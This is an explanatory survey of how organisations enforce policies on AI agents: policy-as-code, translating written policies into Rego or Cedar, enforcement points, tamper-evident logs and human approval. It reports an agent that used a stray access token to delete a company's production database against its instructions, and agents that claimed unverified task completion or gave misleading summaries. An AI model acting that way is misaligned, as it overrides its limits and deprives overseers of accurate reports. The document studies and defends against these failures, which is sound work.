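Some conditions cannot be written as formal rules. A policy engine can check whether a customer has explained a name mismatch, but not whether the explanation is believable. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the runs in one of their two benchmarks and 22% in the other need a language model to inspect the content. A typical case is a harmful edit to a file the agent is allowed to change.

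One response is to mix the two methods. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides rules into hard and soft. Breaking a hard rule always leads to a block or an escalation. Breaking a soft rule produces a warning, which a language model may assess in context before the system allows or escalates the action. The paper's examples include a hard rule that escalates payments above a threshold and a soft rule that flags trades in volatile shares.

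The two are less distinct than their names suggest. Cheng and colleagues label one rule on destructive commands "hard" but use a language model to help evaluate it. Their table lists another rule as blocking reads of password files, but their sample code requests human approval instead. They haven't tested the framework in live use or compared it with alternatives.

The case against relying on a language model is that its answers can vary between runs and that text it reads can manipulate it. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model to review commands from the coding agent Claude Code.

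| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, where the command itself showed no sign of the attack. But the comparison favours Tether, because it includes only actions that Tether can model. When given the policy, Auto Mode also produced fewer false positives than Tether.

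A sensible compromise is to let the model make a decision stricter but never looser. Counting deny as stricter than escalate, and escalate as stricter than allow:

```
final decision = the stricter of (hard rules, model's judgement)
```

Someone who manipulates the model can then make it miss a suspicious payment, but can't make it release one that the hard rules block. Each false alarm from the model still takes up an approver's time. Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that developers may switch protections off entirely when policies are too restrictive.

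Asking the model a narrow question also helps. Sapien can ask a model a yes-or-no question about specific values, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The invented bank could ask whether the customer's explanation accounts for the difference between the two names, and escalate if the answer is no. Staff would still have to confirm the account themselves, even if the answer was yes.

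## How written policies are translated into code

Banks usually write their policies as manuals and procedures for people, and someone has to turn the relevant sentences into rules in a language such as Rego or Cedar. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) point out in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* that the analysts, auditors and managers who best understand a policy often don't know the rule language. Developers know the language better but may misread the policy.

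Handwritten rules also contain a lot of errors. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 228 public software projects that use the rule languages Rego, Cedar or OpenFGA. Depending on the language, between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed that language's validation tool. A bank would probably check its rules more carefully than a small public project does, but a machine translation can contain some errors and still be as accurate as a human one.

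It is also much cheaper. Mostofa and colleagues' tool writes and tests a project's policy in about five minutes, for $0.55 to $1.57. The danger is that a language model will produce a rule that runs without errors but means something different from the original sentence.

### From a sentence to a tested rule

Suppose the invented bank's manual has this line: "The operations agent may release held payments of up to £50,000 to confirmed accounts, but it must first obtain approval from a second member of staff." Prose2Policy, which translates written policies into Rego, would process it roughly as follows:

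1. A language model finds the binding sentences, meaning those that state who may or may not do something, and sets aside background and advice.
2. The model replaces words like "it" with the name they refer to, and splits sentences that contain several rules.
3. It extracts the parts of each rule: the decision (allow or deny), the actor, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose.
4. Software compares those parts with a schema, which lists the names and values the organisation's systems use. If the actor, action or resource is missing, the process stops and reports the gap to an administrator.
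5. The model writes the Rego code, with default deny.
6. Other programs check the code's style, compile it and test it. Positive tests are requests the policy should allow, and negative tests are requests it should refuse.

Splitting sentences could easily introduce errors. If the model turns "may release held payments" and "must obtain approval" into two separate permissions, the agent could release held payments without approval, because Rego needs only one matching "allow" rule.

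Matching the policy's words to data fields also takes interpretation. The bank's payment system has no field for "a second member of staff", so somebody has to work out that the phrase means comparing `requested_by` with `approved_by`. "Confirmed" is harder to interpret, because it could mean that staff phoned the customer or only that the bank has paid the account before.

### What the Prose2Policy tests show

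Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran the tool on 485 access-control statements from an existing research dataset.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements supplied | 485 |
| Accepted as clear policies | 389 |
| Compiled successfully | 371 |
| Passed the positive tests | 305 |
| Passed the negative tests | 367 |

The tool compiled 95.3% of the policies it accepted. Of those that compiled, 82.2% passed the positive tests and 98.9% passed the negative ones. Only 63% of all 485 statements led to code that passed the positive tests.

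The 98.9% means little by itself. This complete policy would pass every negative test ever written:

```
default decision := "deny"
```

A policy that denies every agent request can compile and pass all negative tests, which check that forbidden requests are denied. A high score on these tests is useful only if the same policy also allows the requests it should.

The positive score depends heavily on how the tests are generated. It fell from 82.2% to 62.1% when fixed rules generated the tests instead of a language model, while the negative score fell only from 98.9% to 97.1%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the positive failures mainly to the test generators, which handle complex conditions poorly, rather than to the Rego code. They may be right, but if the tests are that unreliable, passing them is also weak evidence that the code is correct.

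A bigger problem is that the tests and the code come from the same extracted parts. If the model fails to extract "a second member of staff" from step 3, the rule won't require approval and no test will check for it, so the tests will still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test generation from code generation, perhaps by using different models or involving people.

### Rules that compile but mean something else

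*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compares a fuller version of this pipeline with a single prompt that asks a model to translate a policy into Rego. Both methods used Claude to translate the same 372 statements. A translation counted as correct only if it compiled, passed the style check and passed both kinds of test. The pipeline translated 50.3% of the statements correctly, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt.

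Most of that gap comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no code. It produced code for only 77 statements, while the pipeline accepted 206. On the 77 that both methods translated, the pipeline was correct 90.9% of the time and the single prompt 74.0%, so breaking a sentence into parts seems to improve the code as well. But the pipeline rejected 166 statements as unclear, even though the dataset's labels gave each one an actor, an action and a resource. A bank would have to code those by hand or leave them out.

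Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four errors that a compiler won't detect:

- The code omits a prohibition and relies on default deny, so a permission elsewhere can let the action through.
- It drops a condition, such as "for their own team".
- It replaces a particular person with a role, so "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- It has no default, so the engine returns no answer for some requests and the enforcement point may treat that as permission.

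Of the eight policies that needed a prohibition, the single prompt produced a proper one for three and the pipeline did so for seven. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the human-only tier depends on such prohibitions to remain human-only if someone later adds a broad permission.

The pipeline also adjusts its tests to fit the code, which weakens the 50.3% figure. Suppose the generated rule wrongly requires a payment to have come from a branch. A positive test that doesn't mention a branch should fail and expose the mistake. Instead, the software reads the rule's conditions and adds any missing fields to the test, so it passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure shows that the rules work, not that they fully match what the policy's author intended.

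Mostofa and colleagues avoid some of this by having one model write the policy and a different model write the tests. They start from a project's code, comments and documentation, without a separate written policy. After repairs, 99–100% of the generated policies were valid, but their decisions matched the tests only 76.3–80.2% of the time for Rego and 82.0–86.5% for Cedar. In a manual review of 390 tests, 91.5–96.9% were correct, so bad tests probably explain only part of the disagreement. Even when a policy matches its tests, both may contain the same misinterpretation of a comment.

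A stricter test compares the generated policy with one that someone else has already compiled from the same requirements. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 200 cases in *AutoCedar*, using Cedar's solver to check whether the two policies permit exactly the same requests. Their system's policy was equivalent in 89.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

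AutoCedar settles what the requirements mean before a model writes the final policy. It breaks them into small conditions, which a reviewer approves one at a time, and then checks the policy against the approved conditions. If a document doesn't state whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system refers the question to the reviewer. But the reviewer can be another language model, so a person may not have read the approved conditions.

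In one example, an app for sharing a new album has a rule that band members may download any track. One translation gives each user a role and checks that the role is "band member", which would let a member of any band download the album. The correct translation checks that the user belongs to the band that made the album. If the reviewer accepts the wrong version, no later check can detect the mistake, because the solver compares the final policy with what the reviewer approved.

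### An 88-rule policy for medical records

Mondl and colleagues tried automatic translation on a much longer policy, with 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Hong and colleagues had written the policy with help from a language model for an earlier project and had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In the new pipeline, a model writes the rules in Cedar, and Cedar's tools check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. Another model then checks whether the code reflects the original text, and any criticism goes back to the first model for another attempt.

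Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through the finished rules and counted how many the rules would have stopped. The recordings came from MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated medical-records system. Cedar can block tool calls but not conversation, so the most informative figures cover runs in which the agent tried to write something to a record:

| Agent's setup | Ordinary tasks stopped | Adversarial tasks stopped |
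|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 of 89 (100%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| A separate tool for each operation | 79 of 84 (94.0%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| Separate tools plus the hand-coded rules | 85 of 86 (98.8%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

The high rates can't distinguish thorough rules from rules that block too much, because Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage and not whether the agent could still do its job. They interpret the rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones do. But the left-hand column contains ordinary tasks, not attacks, and the rules stopped nearly all of those too. A single rule that denied every write would have scored 100% in all six cells.

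The counts for individual rules suggest that the rules blocked too much, at least in these recordings. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's explicit confirmation before writing anything. Both are sensible in a hospital, but if a recorded task had no user available to confirm, they would stop every write, however careful the agent was. A replay also can't show whether the agent would have asked for confirmation after a refusal and then finished the task.

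Another rule looks like a plain mistake for general use. It denies any order for a test or service whose stated priority isn't "stat", the hospital term for immediate, and it fired 280 times. Under the written policy, which is almost the opposite, the agent shouldn't mark an order as stat unless the user has asked for that, and a separate Cedar rule enforces this. Together, the two rules deny a doctor's routine order whether the agent labels it "routine" or "stat", so it can get through only if the agent leaves the priority out. Cedar's check for contradictions wouldn't necessarily catch this, because some orders can still satisfy both rules.

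The "stat" rule came from the earlier project's server code, not from the policy. Mondl and colleagues had a model copy such restrictions to compare the two systems fairly, and they labelled the source of every rule. Of the 39 published prohibitions, 20 came from the server code and 19 from the written policy. The 19 can't be compared directly with the 23 hand-coded rules because one prohibition can cover several sentences, but the count still makes the claim of broader coverage hard to verify.

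The published rules also allow any action that no prohibition covers. If the model fails to translate a prohibition from the written policy, the agent can do whatever that prohibition was meant to prevent. Under default deny, a missing permission would block legitimate work, and staff would probably notice and complain.

### How NOMOS finds rules that can't work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted how often a model's rules are defective before anyone corrects them. They tested their compiler on the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The compiler has four passes:

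1. Parse splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. Extract uses a language model to propose rules for each clause. It is the only pass that uses a model, and it runs five times because the answers vary.
3. Resolve checks each proposed rule against the list of available tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the ones that can't work. The compiler afterwards keeps the rules that most of the five runs agree on.
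4. Materialize writes out the remaining rules with the sentence behind each one, and reports every repair and rejection.

The model can only write rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds", with the condition taken from a fixed list. Yu and colleagues adopted this form after an earlier version produced rules that blocked exactly what the policy permitted. People have to prepare the list, which has 34 conditions across three kinds of business, and record which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition reads.

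The retail policy shows why the rules need checking. It requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. These included the two lookup tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could get past the first step.

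A person would never read the instruction that way, but a policy engine applies the rule exactly as written. NOMOS repairs it with one subtraction:

```
blocked tools = blocked tools − tools that can satisfy the condition
```

The agent can then look up the customer, which unlocks the other tools. Yu and colleagues found five kinds of structural defect like this one:

| Defect | Airline, of 79 proposed rules | Retail, of 53 proposed rules |
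|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Demands customer confirmation for read-only lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |

The final set kept 10 of the 79 airline rules and 5 of the 53 retail rules. These numbers greatly understate the model's performance, because most of the other rules were duplicates produced by reading the same policy five times. NOMOS merged 42 airline duplicates and 45 retail ones. It rejected 27 airline rules and 3 retail rules, including a few that appeared in too few of the five runs.

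Yu and colleagues processed a separate batch of proposed rules with all the checks turned off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for the airline and 3 of the 5 for retail could not function. A stronger model didn't solve the problem. It wrote six airline rules that read arguments the tools don't have, and one that would have permanently blocked all 14 tools because it required authentication, for which the airline system has no tool.

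A defective rule can also block nothing. When Yu and colleagues compiled policies for an office assistant, one rule was supposed to stop emails to people the user hadn't named. It read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was `recipients`. The condition was never true, so the rule allowed every email. This is more dangerous than a deadlock because nobody complains. Yu and colleagues added another check that compares the argument names in the rule and the tool and, if they don't match, switches to a broader condition if one exists.

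### What the structural checks miss

NOMOS checks each rule separately, so it can miss conflicts between rules that are valid on their own. For example, one rule might block tool A until tool B has run, while another blocks tool B until tool A has run, so neither tool can run. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

A rule can also pass every check and still misstate the policy. The airline policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, and NOMOS turned this into a ban on using the flight-update tool for those bookings. But cabin upgrades on the same flights, which the policy allows, also require that tool, so the rule blocked them. The handwritten rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it.

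A telecoms company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. An early compilation of the policy into code produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time the company should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying past conversations, not by examining the rule.

The compiler can miss sentences. It proposed rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. Two retail clauses, including one on where refunds may go, never became rules. Some of the skipped sections may contain nothing a machine could enforce, but someone has to read them to find out. At the invented bank, a reviewer would need to go through the manual and check that each binding sentence has a rule, because reading only the generated rules wouldn't reveal what was missing.

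### Leaving the judgement to a model

Another approach is to translate the policy into instructions for a language model, which judges each case while the agent is running. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, built such a system for two business assistants, one in human resources and one in security operations. The system reads design documents and sorts the rules it finds into permitted and forbidden inputs and outputs. It then writes a prompt containing those rules with examples of each. A security engineer reviews the prompt, and a model uses it to classify the assistant's inputs and outputs.

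This avoids much of the mapping problem, because nobody has to find a field for every idea. For example, a model can assess whether a message contains "non-HR content", which would be hard to express in Rego. But the decisions are less predictable. The system classified 68–73% of test cases correctly with GPT-4o as the judge, and as few as 32% with a much smaller model. Current models would probably do considerably better than GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026.

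Finding the rules was harder than applying them. The best model found 53.3% of the rules that engineers had identified for the human resources assistant, and only 19.4% for the security assistant. Those figures also come from older models, but any system that starts from a document has to find the rules in it first, whether it then writes code or a prompt.

Asking a model about every action also takes time. When Yu and colleagues had a model read the conversation before each change to the airline's database, runs took 74% longer than with compiled rules. The agent did about equally well at its tasks with either method.

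*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two methods. Its compiler turns a policy into narrow questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code for facts that software can check. An independent reviewer answers the questions before each change to a database. One question is whether the agent listed the details of a cancellation and the user then explicitly said yes. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the same two steps, but NOMOS's coded rule checks only for the yes, so a customer who agreed without seeing the details would satisfy it.

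## Where rules are enforced and how enforcement fails

Even a correctly translated rule does nothing unless part of the system applies it before an action takes effect. Suppose the invented bank's agent decides to delete old backups to free disk space. The bank could put an enforcement point at any of six places between that decision and the disk.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses | Who runs it |
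|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration check before deployment | A proposed file that removes the backup store or shortens how long it keeps copies | Deletions that don't start from a configuration file | The engineering team |
| Admission control in a cluster | A request to delete a storage volume | Deletion of files inside the volume | The cluster's administrators |
| Tool-call gateway | A call to `delete_backups` and its arguments | What a general command does once it starts | The team that runs the agents |
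| Operating system | File deletions by any program on the machine | Deletions on another company's servers | The server administrators |
| Limited credentials | Whether this login may delete backups at all | Whether this particular deletion is wise | The security team, within the options a supplier offers |
| The backup system itself | Every deletion request, and which copies would remain | Why the agent wants the deletion | The system's owner, often a supplier |

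Yang and colleagues describe four ways to manage cloud resources, and a configuration check covers only one of them. The others are programming libraries, typed commands and the provider's website. A bank that relies on this check therefore has to keep its agent from using the other three or check them separately.

Admission control is a feature of Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running applications across a group of machines, known as a cluster. It can reject a change even after Kubernetes has confirmed who sent the request and that they have permission. It applies to objects that Kubernetes manages, such as a volume that holds backups, but not to the files inside the volume.

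Enforcement points near the agent have more information about its task, while those near the data cover more of the routes to the data. For example, the gateway may have information showing that the agent is clearing a payment backlog. The backup system may be able to identify only the login that sent the request, but it receives the request whichever tool the agent used.

### Complete mediation

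Checking an AI agent's tool calls isn't enough, mainly because the security principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every protected object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975.

If the agent can delete backups only through `delete_backups`, a gateway in front of that tool can check every deletion. But many agents can also run shell commands, and a gateway that checks only a command's text can miss what a script does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or connect to a network.

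One of ActPlane's example rules comes from a project whose cloud storage looks like an ordinary folder. The rule blocks the agent, and any program it starts, from deleting files in that folder. A bank could protect a backup folder the same way.

To find out what such rules would need to cover, Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents. They divided the files into 2,116 statements:

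- 64% of all the statements were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on an action;
- 83% of those policies involved system actions or files that software could observe, while the rest concerned matters such as tone or reasoning;
- 74% of those observable policies depended on context, such as which command runs "the full test suite" or whether the user had given permission.

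Each percentage applies to the group before it, so only about 300 of the 1,361 policies, or 22%, were both observable and explicit enough to become fixed rules without further information. ActPlane could enforce 45% of the policies once it had the context, because many of the others required inspecting file contents. AI agents did most of the labelling, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. A bank's manual may be more explicit than a coding project's instructions, but a rule such as "do not delete backups that are still in use" still requires someone to establish which backups those are.

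ActPlane lets the agent write the detailed rules, because the agent has already read the project's files. The agent can add restrictions for itself but can't loosen any rule that was in place before it started. A bank could therefore have people write the rules that matter most and let the agent add narrower ones.

In a test on 190 recorded coding runs, ActPlane detected 77% of violations, compared with 34–40% for three systems that checked tool calls. It wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 runs that followed the rules, mostly because the rules were too broad. It slowed typical agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

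ActPlane also missed some changes inside databases and file services running in separate containers (isolated environments for software). If the bank keeps its backups with a cloud provider, its operating system can detect a connection to the provider but usually not an encrypted request to delete data there.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it encountered a login mismatch. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to tell PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, to delete a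 storage volume.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. Written instructions had told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage.

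When Crane wrote, the data still seemed lost and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered the database. Railway kept separate offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

A token with narrower rights would have stopped the deletion. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live database, but one limited to the live environment might have, because these limits restrict where a token works and not necessarily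 which operations it can perform. Managing domains and deleting data therefore need separate permissions.

Railway's own systems could have made the deletion reversible. When a customer deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Because the API bypassed this safeguard, the design failed to provide complete mediation. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, Railway's staff explained the gap to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applied to both routes.

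The other enforcement points were less likely to help. A configuration check would have had no file to examine. A tool-call gateway could have blocked the command if its rules covered direct requests to Railway. The operating system could have kept the token from leaving the machine, but only if someone had marked the file containing it as sensitive, and PocketOS didn't know how powerful the token was.

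Delayed deletion also protects only the kind of object it applies to. In the later support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. Staff replied that the safeguard covered deleted volumes, but this volume still existed.

Giving the agent no credentials for live systems can reduce these risks. *Beyond the Black Box* (Thatikonda, 2026) recommends that the agent submit a structured request to a separate program, which holds the credentials and runs only approved actions. The bank would also need to remove old tokens from any machine the agent can search, or the agent might find one that lets it bypass the program, as an agent did at PocketOS.

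### When a backup is safe to delete

Even if the invented bank's agent has permission to delete backups and every request passes through the policy engine, the engine could still approve a disastrous deletion. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent has to keep a database's disk use below 80%. The agent finds the backup volume 95% full and decides to empty a folder named "active". It takes the name to mean backups still in progress, but the folder contains the only copies from which the company could restore its database.

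The command is valid, the agent has permission to run it, and it matches an approved pattern. He and Yu conclude that engines such as Open Policy Agent can't catch this kind of error because they check a request's structure and not its meaning. That is true of a rule that considers only the command, but a rule can also use facts about the backups:

```
allow deletion of backup b only if another backup c
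    covers the same data and dates,
    is in a separate store,
    passed a restore test in the last 30 days,
    and is not itself awaiting deletion
```

Rego or Cedar could apply a rule like this if another program supplied the facts. It is harder to recognise that the condition matters and to keep accurate records of it. A list of files can show that a second copy exists, but only a restore test gives good evidence that the copy works.

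Keeping backups in a separate store reduces the risk that one mistake destroys both the database and its backup. Railway's *postgres backups restores* recommends scheduled copies to a separate storage bucket, either at Railway or elsewhere. A bucket outside Railway is safer if a single Railway token could otherwise reach both the database and the backup.

As with payment amounts, the engine should take these facts from the system's own records, never from the agent. An agent that misunderstands "active" may well describe the files as obsolete. The backup system also has to update its records in the same step as each decision, as with the running total for split payments. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could delete both copies.

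### Requiring evidence before execution

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, build this distrust of the agent into a policy engine. The agent proposes an action, while the organisation's own systems supply the identity and evidence, such as an approved change ticket or a security review. The engine then applies these rules in order:

```
deny     if any matching rule denies the action
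review   if any matching rule asks for review,
         or required evidence is missing,
         or no rule matches
allow    otherwise
```

"Review" means the same as "escalate". This design sends unfamiliar actions to a person instead of denying them by default. That avoids permanently blocking every new kind of work, but it gives approvers more to read.

Each requirement calls for a particular type of evidence, so loosely relevant documents can't replace a missing change approval, however many there are. For the backup deletion, the bank could require a recent restore test and a record of the remaining copy. If either were missing or out of date, the deletion would wait for a person to review it.

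The final decision follows fixed rules, but a statistical score helps determine whether each document counts as evidence. The score depends on features such as the document's source, its signature and whether it contradicts other records. A forged or outdated restore report that passed this test could still lead the engine to allow the deletion.

Cautious enforcement leads to unnecessary review. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report no wrongly allowed actions in 60,000 artificial cases. But on a separate set of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, the rule-based engines were more cautious than two human reviewers, and a language model matched the reviewers more closely. Someone also has to create and maintain the evidence, including running the restore tests.

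### Asking several validators

He and Yu propose a panel of AI validators to catch mistakes that fixed rules might miss. Each validator receives the proposed action and its supporting evidence but cannot change the live system. One might act as a security auditor and another as a database administrator. The panel uses language models from several families because two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

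The system first calculates the consequence score *R*, which determines how much agreement it needs:

```
base = max(blast radius × privilege,
           γ × irreversibility,
           λ × data sensitivity)

R = 1 − (1 − base) × (1 − η × uncertainty)
```

All the inputs range from 0 to 1, and the organisation chooses the constants γ, λ and η. Suppose permanent deletion has an irreversibility of 1, γ is 0.8, and the other two terms are lower, so the base score is 0.8. If incomplete evidence gives an uncertainty of 0.5 and η is also 0.5, *R* rises to 0.85. Missing information can therefore raise the score but never reduce it.

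The system weights each approval by the validator's past reliability and the system's confidence in that vote. The weighted total must pass a threshold that rises with *R*, and certain validators can veto the action. A separate program verifies the signed votes before it makes the change, so neither the agent nor the panel needs credentials for the live system.

In tests on cloud, database and security scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe actions and the panel approved 0.3%. Three validators that each had an 18.5% error rate would all approve about 0.6% of unsafe actions (0.185³) if their errors were independent, but 18.5% if they always made the same errors. He and Yu therefore measure how often validators fail together and limit that correlation when choosing the panel, though they acknowledge that different model families may share training data and biases.

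The 0.3% figure excludes ambiguous scenarios, a serious limitation for the backup case, where the trouble started with an ambiguous folder name. Validators can also make the same mistake as the agent if they receive its explanation but no reliable list of restore points. They may also follow malicious instructions hidden in the proposal or evidence.

The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the action's risk, plus the cost of several model calls. That delay would be reasonable for a backup deletion but far too slow for a card payment that needs a decision within milliseconds. The restorable-copy rule is cheaper and more predictable than a panel for backups, so a bank would do better to write that rule first and use validators for risks it can't express as rules.

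### Protecting the engine and its log

An agent that could edit its policy engine or decision log could undo all these precautions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine. Hardware encrypts the machine's memory, so even the cloud operator can't read it.

Within that machine, Omega runs the policy engine at a higher hardware privilege level than the agents. The agents can't read or alter the engine's memory, and they have no direct network access. Every message to an outside tool or another agent has to pass through the engine, which uses Open Policy Agent to evaluate the rules. A check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a response from the language model.

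The prototype did not include the separation between privilege levels, so the tests can't establish that the barrier between agent and engine would hold. Bodea and colleagues estimated that adding the separation would cause very little delay. Omega also can't control what an outside tool does after receiving an approved request.

Omega's log is append-only: the system can add entries but not change old ones. It is also tamper-evident, so an auditor can detect an alteration. Each stored entry includes a number from a protected counter that only increases. If someone replaces the log with an older copy, its numbers no longer match the counter.

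VeriWeave uses a different method, known as a hash chain. It gives each record a short digital fingerprint calculated from the record's contents and the previous fingerprint:

```
fingerprint(n) = SHA-256(fingerprint(n − 1) + record(n))
```

Changing one record changes its fingerprint and every later fingerprint. But someone who controls the whole log could rewrite a record and recalculate the fingerprints from there on. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore advise storing the latest fingerprint somewhere else or signing it with a protected key. In the invented bank, neither the log nor that fingerprint should be on a disk the agent can clean up.

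### When the engine stops working

If the policy engine crashes or loses its network connection, the enforcement point still has to handle the agent's next request. A system that fails closed blocks the request, and one that fails open lets it through. Failing closed suits payments, which can usually wait.

Blocking the backup deletion can also cause harm. If the disk is 95% full and the agent can't free any space, the payment database may eventually stop. But if the enforcement point fails open, the agent may delete the only working backup. The bank needs a third option, such as extra disk space that an engineer can add without the engine, or permission for the agent to move backups to cheaper storage under the last approved rules.

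Even a reliable engine can cause noticeable interruptions. One that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. If an action needed votes from all five members of a validator panel, and each member had the same availability and failed independently, the panel would be unavailable for about 44 hours a year.

Kubernetes lets administrators choose, for each external admission check, whether requests fail or proceed when the check doesn't respond. A check that fails closed can block its own repair if restarting it requires a change it must approve. Administrators can exempt the parts of the cluster they need for recovery, but each exemption is a deliberate gap in complete mediation, so it should be narrow and inaccessible to agents.

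Someone may also disable the engine on purpose. Bodea and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks, which overload or block a system, from the threats Omega addresses. A hospital or electricity company that fails closed therefore needs a way for authorised staff to keep essential services running without the agent or its engine. Staff should have separate credentials for this, and a separate log should record their actions.

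## Human approval, records and changes of tier

The approval tier depends on how well people review requests, and in experiments from 2026 they often approved bad ones.

### An escalation, step by step

In the invented bank, the engine escalates the £40,000 release because only ops-14, the employee who gave the agent its task, has approved it. A sound procedure would continue like this:

1. The enforcement point stores the exact call, including the payment number and amount, and returns "pending" to the agent. The agent can work on other payments but can't alter the stored call.
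2. The system sends the request to people on the approvers' list, other than ops-14, who have authority over payments of this size.
3. An approver sees the payment's details, the rule that caused the escalation and the consequences of releasing the money. They approve or refuse, and give a reason.
4. After an approval, the engine evaluates the stored call again using current facts. If the fraud team has blocked the payee in the meantime, the engine denies the release.
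5. If nobody responds within a set time, the request expires and the payment stays on hold.
6. The decision log records the request, what the approver saw, who decided what, and whether the payment went out.

An approval should cover one call and expire soon after it is granted. Otherwise, the agent could reuse it for another payment, or release the approved payment a week later, when the facts have changed.

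Kang has no equivalent of step 5. A coding agent in GAIE's strictest tier stops and waits for a person, with no time limit. For reversible actions, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, instead suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. That could suit moving backups to cheaper storage, but it would be reckless for a £40,000 payment, which would go out if the approver didn't see the request in time.

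### What the approver needs to see

An approver should see facts from the bank's own systems, because an agent's summary can mislead even when every sentence is true. The agent might describe the £40,000 as the last payment in the backlog and report that the disk fault is fixed, without mentioning that the fraud checks held the payment because of a name mismatch. The approver needs to see that mismatch, the account details, and who confirmed the account and how. The agent's explanation can appear underneath, clearly labelled.

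*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study of a web-browsing agent in which a summary misled a participant who was ordering a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the basket, but the browser showed only two.

An agent's claim that it has finished a task also needs checking. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 coding sessions by one developer. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing files, but for 186 of them (57.8%) the logs contained no check between the edit and the claim. Some of that work was probably fine, but an approver couldn't have known which.

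Raw technical detail can be as unhelpful as a summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 31 of them to approval prompts that users couldn't properly assess. One example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which shows the command but not its effects. Hsu and colleagues expect the approver to see the specific resource an action would affect, so for a deletion the bank should list the backup copies as well as the command. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also care whether the action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it and work out afterwards what happened.

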